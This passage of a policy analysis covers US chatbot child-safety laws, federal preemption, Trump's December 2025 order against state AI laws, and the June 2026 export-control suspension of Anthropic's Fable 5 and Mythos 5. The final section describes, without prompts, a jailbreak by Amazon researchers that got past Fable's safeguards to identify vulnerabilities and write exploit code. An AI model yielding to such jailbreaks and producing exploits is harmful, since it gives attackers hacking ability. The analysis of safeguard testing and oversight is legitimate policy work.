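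Conservatives who favor these laws base their case on protecting the family. *Beyond Safetyism*, an August 2025 essay in *American Affairs*, argues that children learn to deal with people by experiencing their anger, inconsistency and betrayals as well as their loyalty. A chatbot that is always available and flattering, the essay argues, teaches them the wrong lessons. On this view, a market is useful when it serves families and communities, and the law should restrain it when it profits from weakening them, even if no one dies and a court couldn't put a dollar value on the harm.

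The essay distinguishes what AI can do from how companies present it. A system that helps cure cancer doesn't need to flirt or act like a friend. Companies add those features because keeping people engaged makes money. The essay would therefore require a parent's consent or a teacher's supervision before a minor could use most AI tools, just as the law keeps children from driving cars or buying alcohol and tobacco. It says this would hardly slow American competition with China, where most AI research goes into robotics and industry. It adds that most AI companies already said their products weren't suitable for children but did little to check ages.

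States have long used their police power to protect children. They run schools, set drinking ages and decide custody disputes. An opinion article for Fox News, written during the fight over the ten-year bar, says at least twelve states had required age checks or parental consent for social media while Congress did nothing. Parents can also reach a state legislator more easily than a federal agency.

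Several Republican governors have supported limits on chatbots for children. Governor Spencer Cox of Utah has said he welcomes AI that helps cure diseases but wants to be able to act when a company sells sexualized chatbots to children in his state. Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida has called for parental control over children's use of chatbots. Governor Brad Little of Idaho signed his state's act on March 31, 2026.

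The last part of the argument is that large technology companies have not earned the deference conservatives often give to business. In *Trusting the market on AI isn’t conservative. It’s dangerous* (Washington Examiner, 2026), Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute says that waiting to regulate social media let companies entrench themselves and do nearly irreversible harm to consumers. He cites a figure that 42% of children use chatbots for companionship. American Affairs gives the example of Microsoft, which added its Copilot assistant to children's Windows accounts without telling the parents who had set up its family controls.

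Not all of this supports state laws in particular. American Affairs and Thayer argue for regulation without saying whether Congress or the states should write it. The Fox News article would let Congress place narrow limits on state laws modeled on those of California and Colorado, so it supports state authority mainly for laws it favors. A conservative can defend the distinction by arguing that protecting children is a traditional local duty, while a rule on how companies build models affects the whole country.

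Others on the right want one national rule, or none. Ted Cruz has argued that a patchwork of state laws would slow American companies in their competition with China, and some House Republicans want federal standards for chatbots to replace state ones. Idaho's Republicans also disagreed among themselves over the act, which passed 21 to 12 in the Senate and 54 to 12 in the House (Idaho Legislature, *Senate Bill 1297*, 2026). Miller's analysis for the Idaho Freedom Foundation, also titled *Senate Bill 1297* (2026), marked the bill down for regulating the free market and penalizing nonviolent conduct.

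### Free speech and age checks

In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to minors, ruling that children have free-speech rights and that a state can't restrict what they see simply because it disapproves. Rules about what a chatbot may tell a child could be challenged on the same grounds. California's ban on romantic talk is based entirely on what the chatbot says, and a ban on encouraging emotional reliance might also cover a sympathetic answer to a grieving teenager.

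In response, American Affairs cites *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, the 2025 decision in which the Supreme Court upheld age checks for pornographic websites. But that case concerned sexual material that minors have no constitutional right to see, whereas they do have a right to most of what a chatbot tells them about history or algebra. Time limits and rules on notifications are easier to defend because they apply regardless of what the chatbot says. Conway's ruling helps the states only a little because she postponed deciding whether a chatbot's output is speech.

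To protect children, chatbot operators have to identify them, which usually means checking adults' ages too. Idaho avoids this by protecting only users the operator knows or is reasonably certain are minors, though Miller complained that Idaho's bill didn't say how a company should find out. California instead makes operators determine everyone's age or treat everyone as a child. For an adult whose age the operator hasn't confirmed, the chatbot could therefore stop after two hours and remember nothing.

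Eichen and Leong (2026) explain in *Adam's Law* how age checks should work. For apps, a phone's operating system will collect the user's age during setup and tell the developer only which of four age ranges the user is in. This reveals much less than a driver's license. If a website gets no such signal, the proposed state rules would accept facial analysis, government identification or a cryptographic proof that the user is an adult, but not the user's own statement.

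The cryptographic method largely answers the privacy objection, but the other two do so only if companies delete the images and documents. The Character.AI bankruptcy is a reason to worry that they won't. *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (TechSpot, November 2026) reported that the states feared a buyer would get users' private conversations. The company said it would not transfer the accounts or data of minors.

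### Who decides what is too addictive

The same feature can be useful or harmful. Memory helps a tutor keep track of a student's mistakes, and it also makes a simulated boyfriend more convincing. Narrow rules are clearer than broad ones but easier to avoid. Idaho's covers only unpredictable rewards given with the intent to increase use, so a company could stop awarding points and rely on flattery. Adam's Law has a broader rule against praise "disproportionate to the context," which leaves companies unsure what is allowed because reasonable people will disagree about when it applies.

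California's other new law on addictive design has the same problem. It requires social media companies to either stop offering features such as infinite scroll and autoplay to users under 16 or keep those users out. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, argued that the definition is so broad that the law would effectively ban younger teenagers from social media (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). A list of specific features that legislators update occasionally would be easier to follow than a general ban on addictive products.

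Ball complains that judges and juries second-guess engineers. Two juries could look at the same feed and reach opposite verdicts, and neither verdict would tell the company how to design the next one. Supporters of the lawsuits reply that juries have judged the design of cars and medicines for decades. Juries also see evidence that legislatures don't, because plaintiffs can obtain internal documents. A statute like Idaho's reduces the uncertainty by naming what is forbidden, so someone who distrusts juries has some reason to prefer specific laws to none. But Idaho left enforcement to its attorney general and created no new right for families to sue, so families depend on an official who may be busy or unwilling to act.

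Other critics say that parents should supervise their own children. Newsom answered that parents "can't compete with the engineering." Parents also face other difficulties. Taking away a child's phone cuts the child off from friends, and a parent who doesn't know that a chatbot is acting as a girlfriend has no reason to intervene. The better design rules give parents more control. Adam's Law, for example, lets parents raise its two-hour limit.

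But that control requires a parent to link an account. If no parent does, nobody can change the defaults, even for a responsible 17-year-old. Some teenagers also have good reason to hide a conversation from a parent. California's law partly addresses this by excusing the operator from notifying a parent when doing so would put the child at risk of serious harm, though it's hard to see how a company would know about that risk.

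### Federal bills and the exemption for child safety

The strictest well-known federal proposal is the GUARD Act, which Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced in the Senate in October 2025. As introduced, it would ban AI companions for minors, require chatbot companies to verify every user's age, and make chatbots disclose every 30 minutes that they aren't human. It would also create criminal fines of up to $100,000 for companies that knowingly offer minors chatbots that solicit sexual conduct or encourage suicide. No state in the table has a law that strict. The act would protect children in states that never pass their own law, but age checks would reduce adults' privacy in every state.

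Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, have also proposed the AI LEAD Act, which would treat AI systems as products and let people sue in federal court over defective designs. The act would settle whether AI systems are products, which Conway decided for only one case, but it would leave more decisions to juries. In the House, the SAFE Bots Act would require disclosures, crisis information and break reminders for minors. It would override state rules on those subjects, so a weaker federal reminder would probably replace Washington's hourly one.

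Most broader proposals to preempt state AI law have called for exempting child-safety laws. The five-year compromise of 2025 listed them as exempt, though Senator Blackburn abandoned it because she thought the protection inadequate. President Trump's December 2025 order on state AI laws also called for an exemption. One reason is that a preemption bill needs nearly every Republican vote, and it would lose Republican votes if it seemed to protect chatbot companies from grieving parents. The companies also have less to gain from preempting child-safety laws than from preempting rules for building models. OpenAI supported Adam's Law, and a time limit for children in California doesn't change what an adult in Texas can use.

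Depending on its wording, a federal draft that exempts only laws protecting children could override the parts of state laws that protect adults. SB 243's suicide protocol and its right to sue cover users of every age, and the deaths the committee lists include that of a 23-year-old man in Texas who had talked to ChatGPT for hours beforehand. Tennessee bars AI systems from posing as licensed mental-health professionals to anyone.

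## The December 2025 executive order against state AI laws

President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws on December 11, 2025, five months after the Senate removed the ten-year bar from the budget bill. He told the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court and the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband money from states that had them. The White House released a short plan for a national standard in March 2026. By December 2026 Congress had not enacted the plan, agencies had missed several of the order's deadlines, and states were still passing AI laws.

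### The instructions to federal agencies

Trump makes three complaints in the order, which the government published as the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Fifty sets of state rules are hard to follow, especially for start-ups. Some states push companies to build "ideological bias" into their models, and his example is Colorado's 2024 act on algorithmic discrimination. Some states also regulate business outside their borders. He gave these instructions:

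- The Justice Department must set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department must publish a list of "onerous" state laws within 90 days. The list must include any that make models alter truthful outputs or that may force companies to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment.
- Commerce must also deny certain broadband funds to the states on that list, as far as federal law allows.
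- All agencies must consider attaching similar conditions to their discretionary grants. A state that already had an offending law could qualify by agreeing not to enforce it while it received the money.
- The FTC must explain when the federal ban on deceptive business practices overrides state laws that require changes to truthful outputs.
- After Commerce publishes its list, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) must consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws.

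The order also required two White House advisers to draft a recommendation for Congress. The recommendation could not propose overriding state laws on child safety, on computing and data-center infrastructure (apart from general permitting reforms), or on a state's own purchase and use of AI. These exemptions apply only to the recommendation, so the order does not bar the Justice Department from suing over a child-safety law.

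### The March 2026 framework

The White House published its recommendation, the National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence, on March 20, 2026. Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) described it as four pages long and closer to a list of priorities than a concrete plan. The framework's central request is that Congress "should preempt state AI laws that impose undue burdens," as quoted in Law360's *White House Pushes Congress To Override State AI Laws* (2026).

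Under the framework, states could not regulate the development of AI, penalize a developer for someone else's illegal use of its model, or unduly burden the use of AI for anything that would be lawful without AI. They would keep their generally applicable laws, including laws that prohibit fraud or protect consumers and children. They would also keep control over where companies build data centers and how state agencies use AI.

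California's SB 53 and the similar laws in New York and Illinois regulate development, so the White House proposal would have Congress displace them. The White House did not propose comparable federal duties. It wanted the national-security agencies to have enough expertise to understand frontier models, and it advised Congress not to create a new AI regulator. The federal government would therefore be responsible for catastrophic risk, but developers would have fewer duties to the public than they have now. Ball's draft statute, by contrast, would have replaced the state disclosure rules with federal ones.

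Existing law would mostly cover discrimination and pricing. An employer may usually turn down an applicant without giving a reason, and a shop may usually charge two customers different prices. Colorado and New York require notices for these lawful acts only when software is involved, so a court could treat the notices as burdens on AI. The court would still have to decide whether a one-sentence notice is an undue burden.

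Both the federal government and the states would protect children. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *The White House's National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the White House wants federal privacy protections and age checks for AI services that children are likely to use. But the framework more clearly spares general state laws, such as bans on child sexual abuse material, than laws written for chatbots. A bill that followed it closely could therefore leave the status of California's Adam's Law in doubt, even though the order had promised to spare state AI laws on child safety.

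Morgan Lewis' *White House AI Framework Puts Federal Preemption at the Center* (2026) described a discussion draft by Senator Blackburn as the clearest example of how Congress could turn the framework into a statute. Blackburn had helped defeat the ten-year bar because Congress had not yet passed protections of its own.

### What a president can do without Congress

An executive order directs federal officials but does not change which laws a state may enforce. Techdirt's *Trump Pretends To Block State AI Laws; Media Pretends That’s Legal* (2025) criticized news reports that Trump had "blocked" state laws. A few days before the signing, Governor DeSantis said that Congress could preempt the states but an executive order could not. Trump concedes this in the order by calling for a national standard made with Congress.

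A president can send government lawyers to argue that a state law already violates the Constitution or a federal statute, but a judge decides whether they are right. Agencies can also write rules that displace state law, but only within the powers Congress has given them. Trump asked the FCC to consider a disclosure standard, but Congress gave the FCC power over communication by wire and radio, which probably does not extend to an AI developer's safety documents.

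The law limits the president's power to withhold grants. Congress controls federal spending, and in 2018 a federal appeals court ruled that Trump could not withhold grants from cities over their immigration policies without Congress's authorization. The Supreme Court also requires a condition on a grant to have some connection to the grant's purpose. Congress created the broadband program in 2021 to bring fast internet to places without it, which has no obvious connection to a state's rules on hiring software. To address this objection, the order tells Commerce to explain how differing state AI laws threaten broadband projects, though a state could reasonably argue that they don't.

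### Whether state AI laws burden interstate commerce

The first ground the order lists for suing states is interstate commerce. Courts place limits on state laws that affect interstate commerce even when Congress has passed no law on the subject, under a doctrine called the dormant Commerce Clause.

The Supreme Court narrowed the doctrine in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers lived in pens too small to turn around in. Californians eat about 13% of the country's pork and import nearly all of it, so most of the farmers who had to change their barns were in other states. The producers conceded that the law treated California farmers and outsiders alike, but argued that a state may not pass a law whose practical effect is to control business elsewhere. All nine justices rejected that rule because many ordinary state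 laws affect what people do in other states. Under that decision, most of the order's complaint about states regulating beyond their borders fails.

The producers also argued that the law's burden on commerce clearly outweighed its local benefits. They lost 5 to 4, but the majority disagreed on why. Justices Gorsuch, Thomas and Barrett thought judges can't weigh farmers' costs against voters' moral views about animals. Justices Sotomayor and Kagan were willing to compare burdens and benefits but found that the producers had not alleged a substantial burden. The four dissenters would have let the case continue, partly because producers can't easily separate the pork that will end up in California from the rest.

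Frazier's point that a company can't train a separate model for one state resembles the dissenters' reasoning. A challenger who proved a much heavier burden than the pork producers did might have won six of those nine votes. SB 53 is a poor target for this challenge because it mainly requires companies to write and publish documents. The cap on self-improving AI that Newsom proposed in November 2026 would be a better target, since it could change the models available in every state.

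Lower courts still enforce one stricter limit, which bars states from controlling transactions that take place entirely elsewhere. In 2025 the Eighth Circuit kept a Minnesota law on generic drug prices on hold because the law in effect controlled sales between companies outside the state. A state AI law that governed dealings with no connection to the state's residents would have the same weakness.

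Courts have rarely tested the commerce argument against AI laws. xAI raised it against Colorado's 2024 act, but the Justice Department did not, and the judge had not ruled on it when the state replaced the act. The better-known rulings have concerned speech, with mixed results. Judges upheld New York's pricing notice and declined to block California's law on disclosing training data. In August 2025, however, a federal judge struck down two California laws on election deepfakes, one because it violated the First Amendment and the other because it conflicted with Section 230. The Section 230 ruling shows that a federal statute written long before modern AI can sometimes displace a state AI law without any action by the president.

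### What each part had produced by December 2026

| Part of the order | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department task force | January 10, 2026 | Created in January; the department has since intervened against Colorado and supported xAI against Minnesota |
| Commerce list of onerous laws | March 11 | Missed; apparently still unpublished |
| Conditions on broadband money | March 11 | Missed; states still awaited guidance on September 30 |
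| FTC policy statement | March 11 | Missed; proposed in July |
| FCC proceeding | 90 days after the Commerce list | Apparently not yet due, for lack of a list |
| Recommendation to Congress | None | Published March 20; not enacted |

The missing list delayed much of the rest of the order. The Justice Department was supposed to use it to decide which laws to consider challenging, and Commerce was supposed to use it to decide which states to deny money. The FCC's deadline is also counted from the date the list is published. Axios noted in April that agencies had little time to develop policies that would survive in court.

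The Justice Department created the task force in January, according to the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year*, and the task force did not need the list to begin. After Colorado, the department's next prominent target was a Minnesota law against "nudification," the use of AI to undress people in photographs. The law, which took effect on August 1, 2026, forbids owners of websites, apps and programs to let users make such images, with penalties of up to $500,000. xAI sued over the law in July, complaining that a company can be liable even if it did not know what a user was doing (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). xAI said it already prohibited nudification.

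The Justice Department filed a statement in the case on August 18. It took no position on whether the judge should temporarily block the law, but argued that Minnesota's definition of an intimate image was broader than the federal one. Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026) quotes the department's example of a generated picture of a shirtless man in a swimming pool, which Minnesota's law would cover and federal law would not. The department invoked Trump's order and warned against state measures that "hinder American national and economic security."

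The swimming-pool example is a fair criticism of the drafting, and some free-speech groups thought parts of the law went too far. But the example does not show a conflict with federal law, because a company can obey both laws by following the stricter one. The national-security warning is less convincing, because a company that blocks fake nudes of Minnesotans can still train and sell the same model for every other purpose.

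Judge Donovan Frank left the law in force in early September. He ruled that xAI had not shown irreparable harm and that the balance of harms favored the state "steeply" (Klasfeld, 2026, *Musk's company loses fight on 'nudification' ban*). He cited a study that counted about 3 million sexualized images, including roughly 23,000 of children, in the 11 days after a social media site launched an AI editing tool. He postponed the First Amendment question, so xAI could still win.

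The order gave the administration much more financial leverage than the $500 million fund that senators had considered tying to the ten-year bar. S&P Global reported that states planned to spend about half of the $42.45 billion broadband program on building networks. In June 2026 about $20 billion was still on hold, and the official in charge promised guidance "this summer" (Roll Call, *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold*, 2026). On September 3 the administration let states use some of the money for another round of construction and postponed decisions on other uses (Neenan, *Some Remaining BEAD Funds to be Used on New Bidding Round*, 2026). At the end of the month, six senators, including the Republicans Susan Collins and Bill Cassidy, asked again for the missing guidance (Keith, *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*, 2026).

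A threat to withhold money works best if states that comply get paid. While the money was on hold for every state, none could get it by repealing an AI law.

Informal pressure may have mattered more. Axios reported that the White House was intervening in Republican-led states to change AI bills it disliked. *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (Levy, 2026), an Associated Press report from June, found that legislators had retreated from broad bills after governors vetoed or derailed them, but were passing more targeted ones. It is hard to tell how much of that retreat the order caused, since governors such as Polis and Newsom had their own objections. On December 1, CCIA, a trade group that favors preemption, released a report on state AI regulation. The report's announcement, *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year* (Jones, 2026), describes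 state regulation as still growing.

### The FTC's theory and EPIC's objection

The FTC proposed its statement on July 1, 2026. The agency reasons that customers expect an AI system to pursue the goals they give it, so a company deceives them if it secretly steers the answers toward another goal, even to comply with a state law. PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* explains how the agency applies this to discrimination, where a developer afraid of liability for unequal results might distort accurate outputs while still advertising accuracy. The FTC Act doesn't expressly preempt state law, so the agency relies on implied preemption.

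EPIC (2026) answered that the federal government can preempt state AI laws only through legislation, not through a policy statement, and that the FTC was threatening companies for obeying the law. The Supreme Court's decision in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009) supports EPIC, because it shows that an agency's opinion that it has preempted a state law doesn't settle the matter. The FDA had declared, in the introduction to a rule on drug labels, that its approval of a label overrode state lawsuits over missing warnings. The Court gave that declaration no weight and let a patient's state-law verdict stand.

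The FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) also weakens its own argument by acknowledging that a company may be able to avoid deception if it is truthful about its model's aims. If so, a company can usually obey both the state and federal laws by telling customers what it has changed. The FTC could still argue that a state law obstructs the federal law's purpose, but that is harder to show when the purpose is to prevent deception and customers know the truth.

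Defenders of the proposal can reply that the FTC has always explained how old statutes apply to new products, and that companies benefit from knowing its view before it sues them. That justifies a statement about secret steering, but not the part about preemption.

### The national market and competition with China

The best argument for the order is that Congress had failed twice in 2025 to limit state AI laws while the states kept passing them. Companies sell the same models nationwide, so a costly rule in one large state could change their products everywhere, and a federal law might come too late to undo that. If a state law is already unconstitutional, suing to block it also takes away no power the state was entitled to.

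Trump adds that the United States is in a race with its adversaries and that American companies must be free of "cumbersome regulation" to win it. The reasoning is that the country with the best AI will have military and economic advantages, and that having the best AI depends on how quickly a country's companies can build and sell models. On this view, fifty state legislatures can slow American companies in ways that China's central government would not allow there. A small delay could matter if the two countries are close.

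Competition with China is a good reason to object to state rules that could stop or delay the training of frontier models, but a weak reason to object to most of the laws states have passed. The notices that Colorado requires for rejected tenants and New York requires beside certain prices take no computing power or researchers away from frontier work. Since 2023, China has itself required providers of public chatbots to undergo security assessments and register their algorithms, and its developers have remained competitive. Supporters of the order can answer that many small burdens add up, and that adoption matters as well as invention because a country gains little from models its businesses are afraid to use. That is plausible, but nobody has measured how much state laws have slowed adoption.

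### Objections from the right and from civil libertarians

Republican state legislators object on grounds of federalism. Both Republicans and Democrats signed the state legislators' 2025 letter against the ten-year bar. The bar would have removed state laws without federal rules to replace them, and the same complaint can be made about the order. Minnesota's nudification ban passed with only one legislator voting against it, so the administration was opposing a law that nearly all of the state's legislators had supported.

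The administration can argue that federalism also protects Texans from rules made in Sacramento, but that argument works only for laws with large effects in other states. Many state officials also want federal rules. In September 2026, a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general asked Congress for a comprehensive framework on AI development (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI*, 2026). Five days later, Charles reported that the head of the Justice Department saw no need for new AI laws and argued that existing rules were enough (*Attorney General Todd Blanche Rejects New AI Laws*, 2026). The department was supporting a challenge to a state law at the time.

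Libertarians who dislike state AI laws also have reason to dislike the FTC's method. The Cato Institute objected to an earlier draft of the order because it would have a federal agency rule on what is true. The Electronic Frontier Foundation made the same objection to the proposed statement in EFF (2026), saying the FTC was meant to be an "arbiter" of which AI outputs are accurate enough. It also feared that vague wording would let officials pressure developers informally. The FTC can answer that it would punish only undisclosed steering, but it would still have to decide which answers a company had distorted. A later administration could use the same power against a chatbot whose answers it considered too conservative.

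The article in Just Security objects to sparing only general laws, and the Minnesota case illustrates its point. A general law on harassment or privacy can punish a man who makes and shares a fake nude of a classmate. It may not reach the company whose tool made the image, and by the time the victim learns who did it, copies may be all over the internet. Judge Frank noted Minnesota's conclusion that acting against users after the images had spread was not enough. The framework would let the state keep the general law but probably not the one aimed at the tool.

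A libertarian can reply that Minnesota should prohibit all tools made for digitally undressing people, whether or not they use AI. That ban would cover an app sold for this purpose but not a general image editor like xAI's, which has many lawful uses and is dangerous only because AI makes the abuse so easy.

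## The June 2026 export-control order against Anthropic's models

Six months after President Trump ordered agencies to fight burdensome state AI laws, his Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most capable models. On June 12, 2026, the department told Anthropic that it needed an export license before any foreign national could use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't reliably tell foreigners from Americans, so it shut both models off for everyone. The public got Fable back on July 1, a few days after some approved American organizations regained access to Mythos. Congress had passed no law on when the government may block an AI model.

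### From Mythos to the shutdown

Anthropic announced its first Mythos model in April 2026. The model was so good at finding software flaws that Anthropic gave it only to selected partners, in a program called Project Glasswing. OpenAI ran a similar program called Daybreak. At that stage the companies themselves chose who got access, according to the CNBC report *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026).

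The announcement changed the administration's position. Bullock recounts that officials who had for months dismissed AI's national-security risks began to consider requiring approval before release, as the FDA does for drugs. Trump chose a milder approach in his June 2 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). The director of the National Security Agency would use classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models." Developers could then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, whom the government would help choose. Participation was voluntary, and the order states that nothing in the section describing this process authorizes a mandatory licensing or preclearance requirement.

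Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 a week later. They were the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer and went to a few Glasswing partners. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the government then learned that Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a way past Fable's safeguards. Their prompts led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

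The two sides disagree about how serious the jailbreak was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. The company later tested eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5, and reported that all of them could produce the same exploit.

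Commerce eased the restrictions in stages. On June 26, it let a list of approved organizations use Mythos 5 and let Anthropic's foreign employees work with it again, according to Tech Policy Press. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, though the filter also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Commerce Secretary Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and address them, according to DW. Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to important new models, along with staff and computing power to test them.

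OpenAI faced similar pressure without a formal order. On June 26, it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. The company said it did not think such a process "should become the long-term default," RANE (2026) reported. The administration approved a broad release about two weeks later.

### How an export rule reached users in the United States

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a license before a company exports sensitive goods or technology. Commerce can impose this requirement on a single company immediately by sending it a private "is informed" letter, and has often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the method familiar but this order's breadth unprecedented, because the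 order covered every foreign national anywhere in the world.

The order applied inside the United States because of a rule on "deemed exports." If a company releases controlled technology to a French citizen visiting Ohio, the law treats this as an export to France. The rule doesn't apply to American citizens or permanent residents, so the order didn't bar them from using Fable 5. They lost access because Anthropic couldn't check each user's nationality.

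It is doubtful that letting someone use a model counts as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that a deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code. A Fable user sends a question and receives an answer, but never sees the model's code or weights. Commerce has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and said in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which Rozenshtein takes as a sign that existing law didn't clearly cover such access.

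The government could reply that access to a model might slowly release its technology, because a foreign company can send the model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation. But engineers can, with effort, work backward from a finished program to its source code, and the rules don't treat sharing the finished program as a deemed export. Rozenshtein also suggests that a particular answer could be controlled technology if it contained information needed for a cyberattack. That theory fits a ban on dangerous answers better than a ban on the whole model.

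Commerce also cited a rule about military-intelligence users from certain countries, including Russia and China, but didn't explain in its letter how that rule justified excluding everyone else. An order limited to the model's weights would have been easier to defend, but it would have affected only Anthropic's foreign employees, and the company might have needed some of them to fix the problem.

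A start-up called Legion LegalTech sued the government in late June (Lawfare). Such a suit is hard to win because the 2018 act exempts export-control decisions from the statute ordinarily used to challenge federal agencies, so a challenger usually has to show that Commerce exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. An earlier article in Just Security predicted that courts would immediately stop any attempt to require licenses without plausible statutory backing. In this case, Anthropic complied within hours, and Commerce itself ended the restriction.

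### Whether this is a licensing system

In *The Many Open Questions*, an October article for Lawfare, Conner (2026) calls the result a "de facto" licensing system. The administration had finished its voluntary framework in August but had not published it. Outsiders still didn't know which models it covered, who could read it, or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

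Conner had made the argument more fully that summer in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Conner argues that if the government punishes one company and the others notice, a program is voluntary in name only, and that the June 12 action contradicted the executive order issued ten days earlier. Strictly, it didn't, because the order says only that its own section on frontier models doesn't authorize licensing, and Commerce used a different law.

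Conner is still right about the practical effect. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the June order's process (S&P Global (2026)). Ramkumar (2026) reports in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* that industry executives also said skipping the review would be risky. The White House denies that it approves releases.

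Ramkumar reported that the August framework covers only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking ability. It exempts American models that anyone can download. The exemption may protect innovation, but it is hard to justify on security grounds, because nobody can recall a downloaded model.

When Trump signed the June order, Ball predicted that it would become involuntary licensing. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), he complains that nobody, including the administration, knows what a company must do to get approval. He also thinks the delays are expensive, arguing in a passage quoted by Willison (2026) that AI companies have only a few months to recover a model's costs before competitors catch up, and that investors in data centers expect to sell to the whole world. OpenAI hired Ball that month, so he had an interest in the question, but a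 company that can't learn the rules has a fair complaint.

Others worry more about political abuse. The James Madison Institute, a free-market group, warned in May that an administration able to hold up a product could demand concessions, including limits on a model's output. Conner imagines officials secretly giving the Republican National Committee early access to a model before an election while denying it to the Democrats. Nobody has shown that anything like this happened.

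It is harder to judge whether the June action was itself retaliation. The administration had been fighting Anthropic since February, when the Department of War declared it a supply-chain risk. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also celebrated the export order. The R Street Institute points out that the same jailbreak worked on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which the government did not restrict. But the administration held back OpenAI's next model two weeks later, which suggests it was worried about more than one company. Conner concedes the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

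### The case for acting first

Defenders of the order argue that a dangerous capability can spread faster than an agency can write rules. In Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, an export attorney calls the government's case persuasive. If officials thought a jailbreak could give foreigners powerful hacking tools, the cautious choice was to stop access at once and settle the technical dispute afterward. They could reverse a mistaken suspension in weeks, but not the damage from an attack on hospitals or banks.

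Even a minor jailbreak could justify concern. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 was the same model, so only its safeguards kept the public from using that ability. If one team could get past them in a small way, another might get much further. Anthropic says that someone will probably find a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities, eventually.

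Defenders can also point out that Anthropic had a stronger filter within three weeks. A Commerce spokesman told Fortune (2026) that the department had protected security while keeping America in the lead. Broad powers also avoid a weakness of detailed laws such as SB 53, whose computing threshold may not cover Mythos. Kessler told the House committee that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security."

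This is a good argument for an emergency power, but a weaker one for using export controls as that power. An American criminal could do as much damage with Fable as a foreign one, yet the order's terms restricted only foreigners. Americans lost access only because Anthropic could not verify nationality. If it could have, the public model would have stayed available to more than 300 million people.

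The evidence behind the order is also uncertain, since Commerce published no assessment. Kessler said that Commerce had relied on its own evaluation of the risk and pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation as the office that makes such assessments. But Anthropic reports that researchers from the center tested Fable's old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Anthropic is not a neutral source, and the government may have had classified information. Kessler also said that the letter had not gone through interagency review and didn't need to.

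The economic risk is another reason for care. RANE warned that the restrictions could slow American companies and help Chinese rivals win foreign customers. CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* argues that in the older debate on export controls, supporters of strict controls underestimate how much they encourage foreign competitors, while supporters of exporting widely overlook real dangers.

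### What a statute could add

Bullock argues that even if the order was justified, the government should not have had to improvise it from laws written for other purposes, and the company should have had due process. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but calls the order the worst version of a licensing system because it was arbitrary and came after release.

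The government can act quickly without secrecy or unlimited discretion. A statute could let an official suspend a model immediately for 14 days, but require the official to show the company the evidence and persuade a judge before extending the suspension. Fable and Mythos were unavailable to the public or restricted for 19 days. Under such a law, the government could still have acted on the evening of June 12, but it would have had to defend its evidence by June 26 to extend the suspension. Conner wants a similar temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure, judicial review and perhaps a way for Congress to overrule the president. Bills in Congress would create emergency powers of this kind.

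The judge would also need a standard to apply. Anthropic has proposed scoring a jailbreak by how much new ability it gives an attacker, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's jailbreak would score low on the first measure because weaker models could do the same things. Anthropic would benefit from a lenient scale, but even an imperfect public scale would let other experts check the government's decision.

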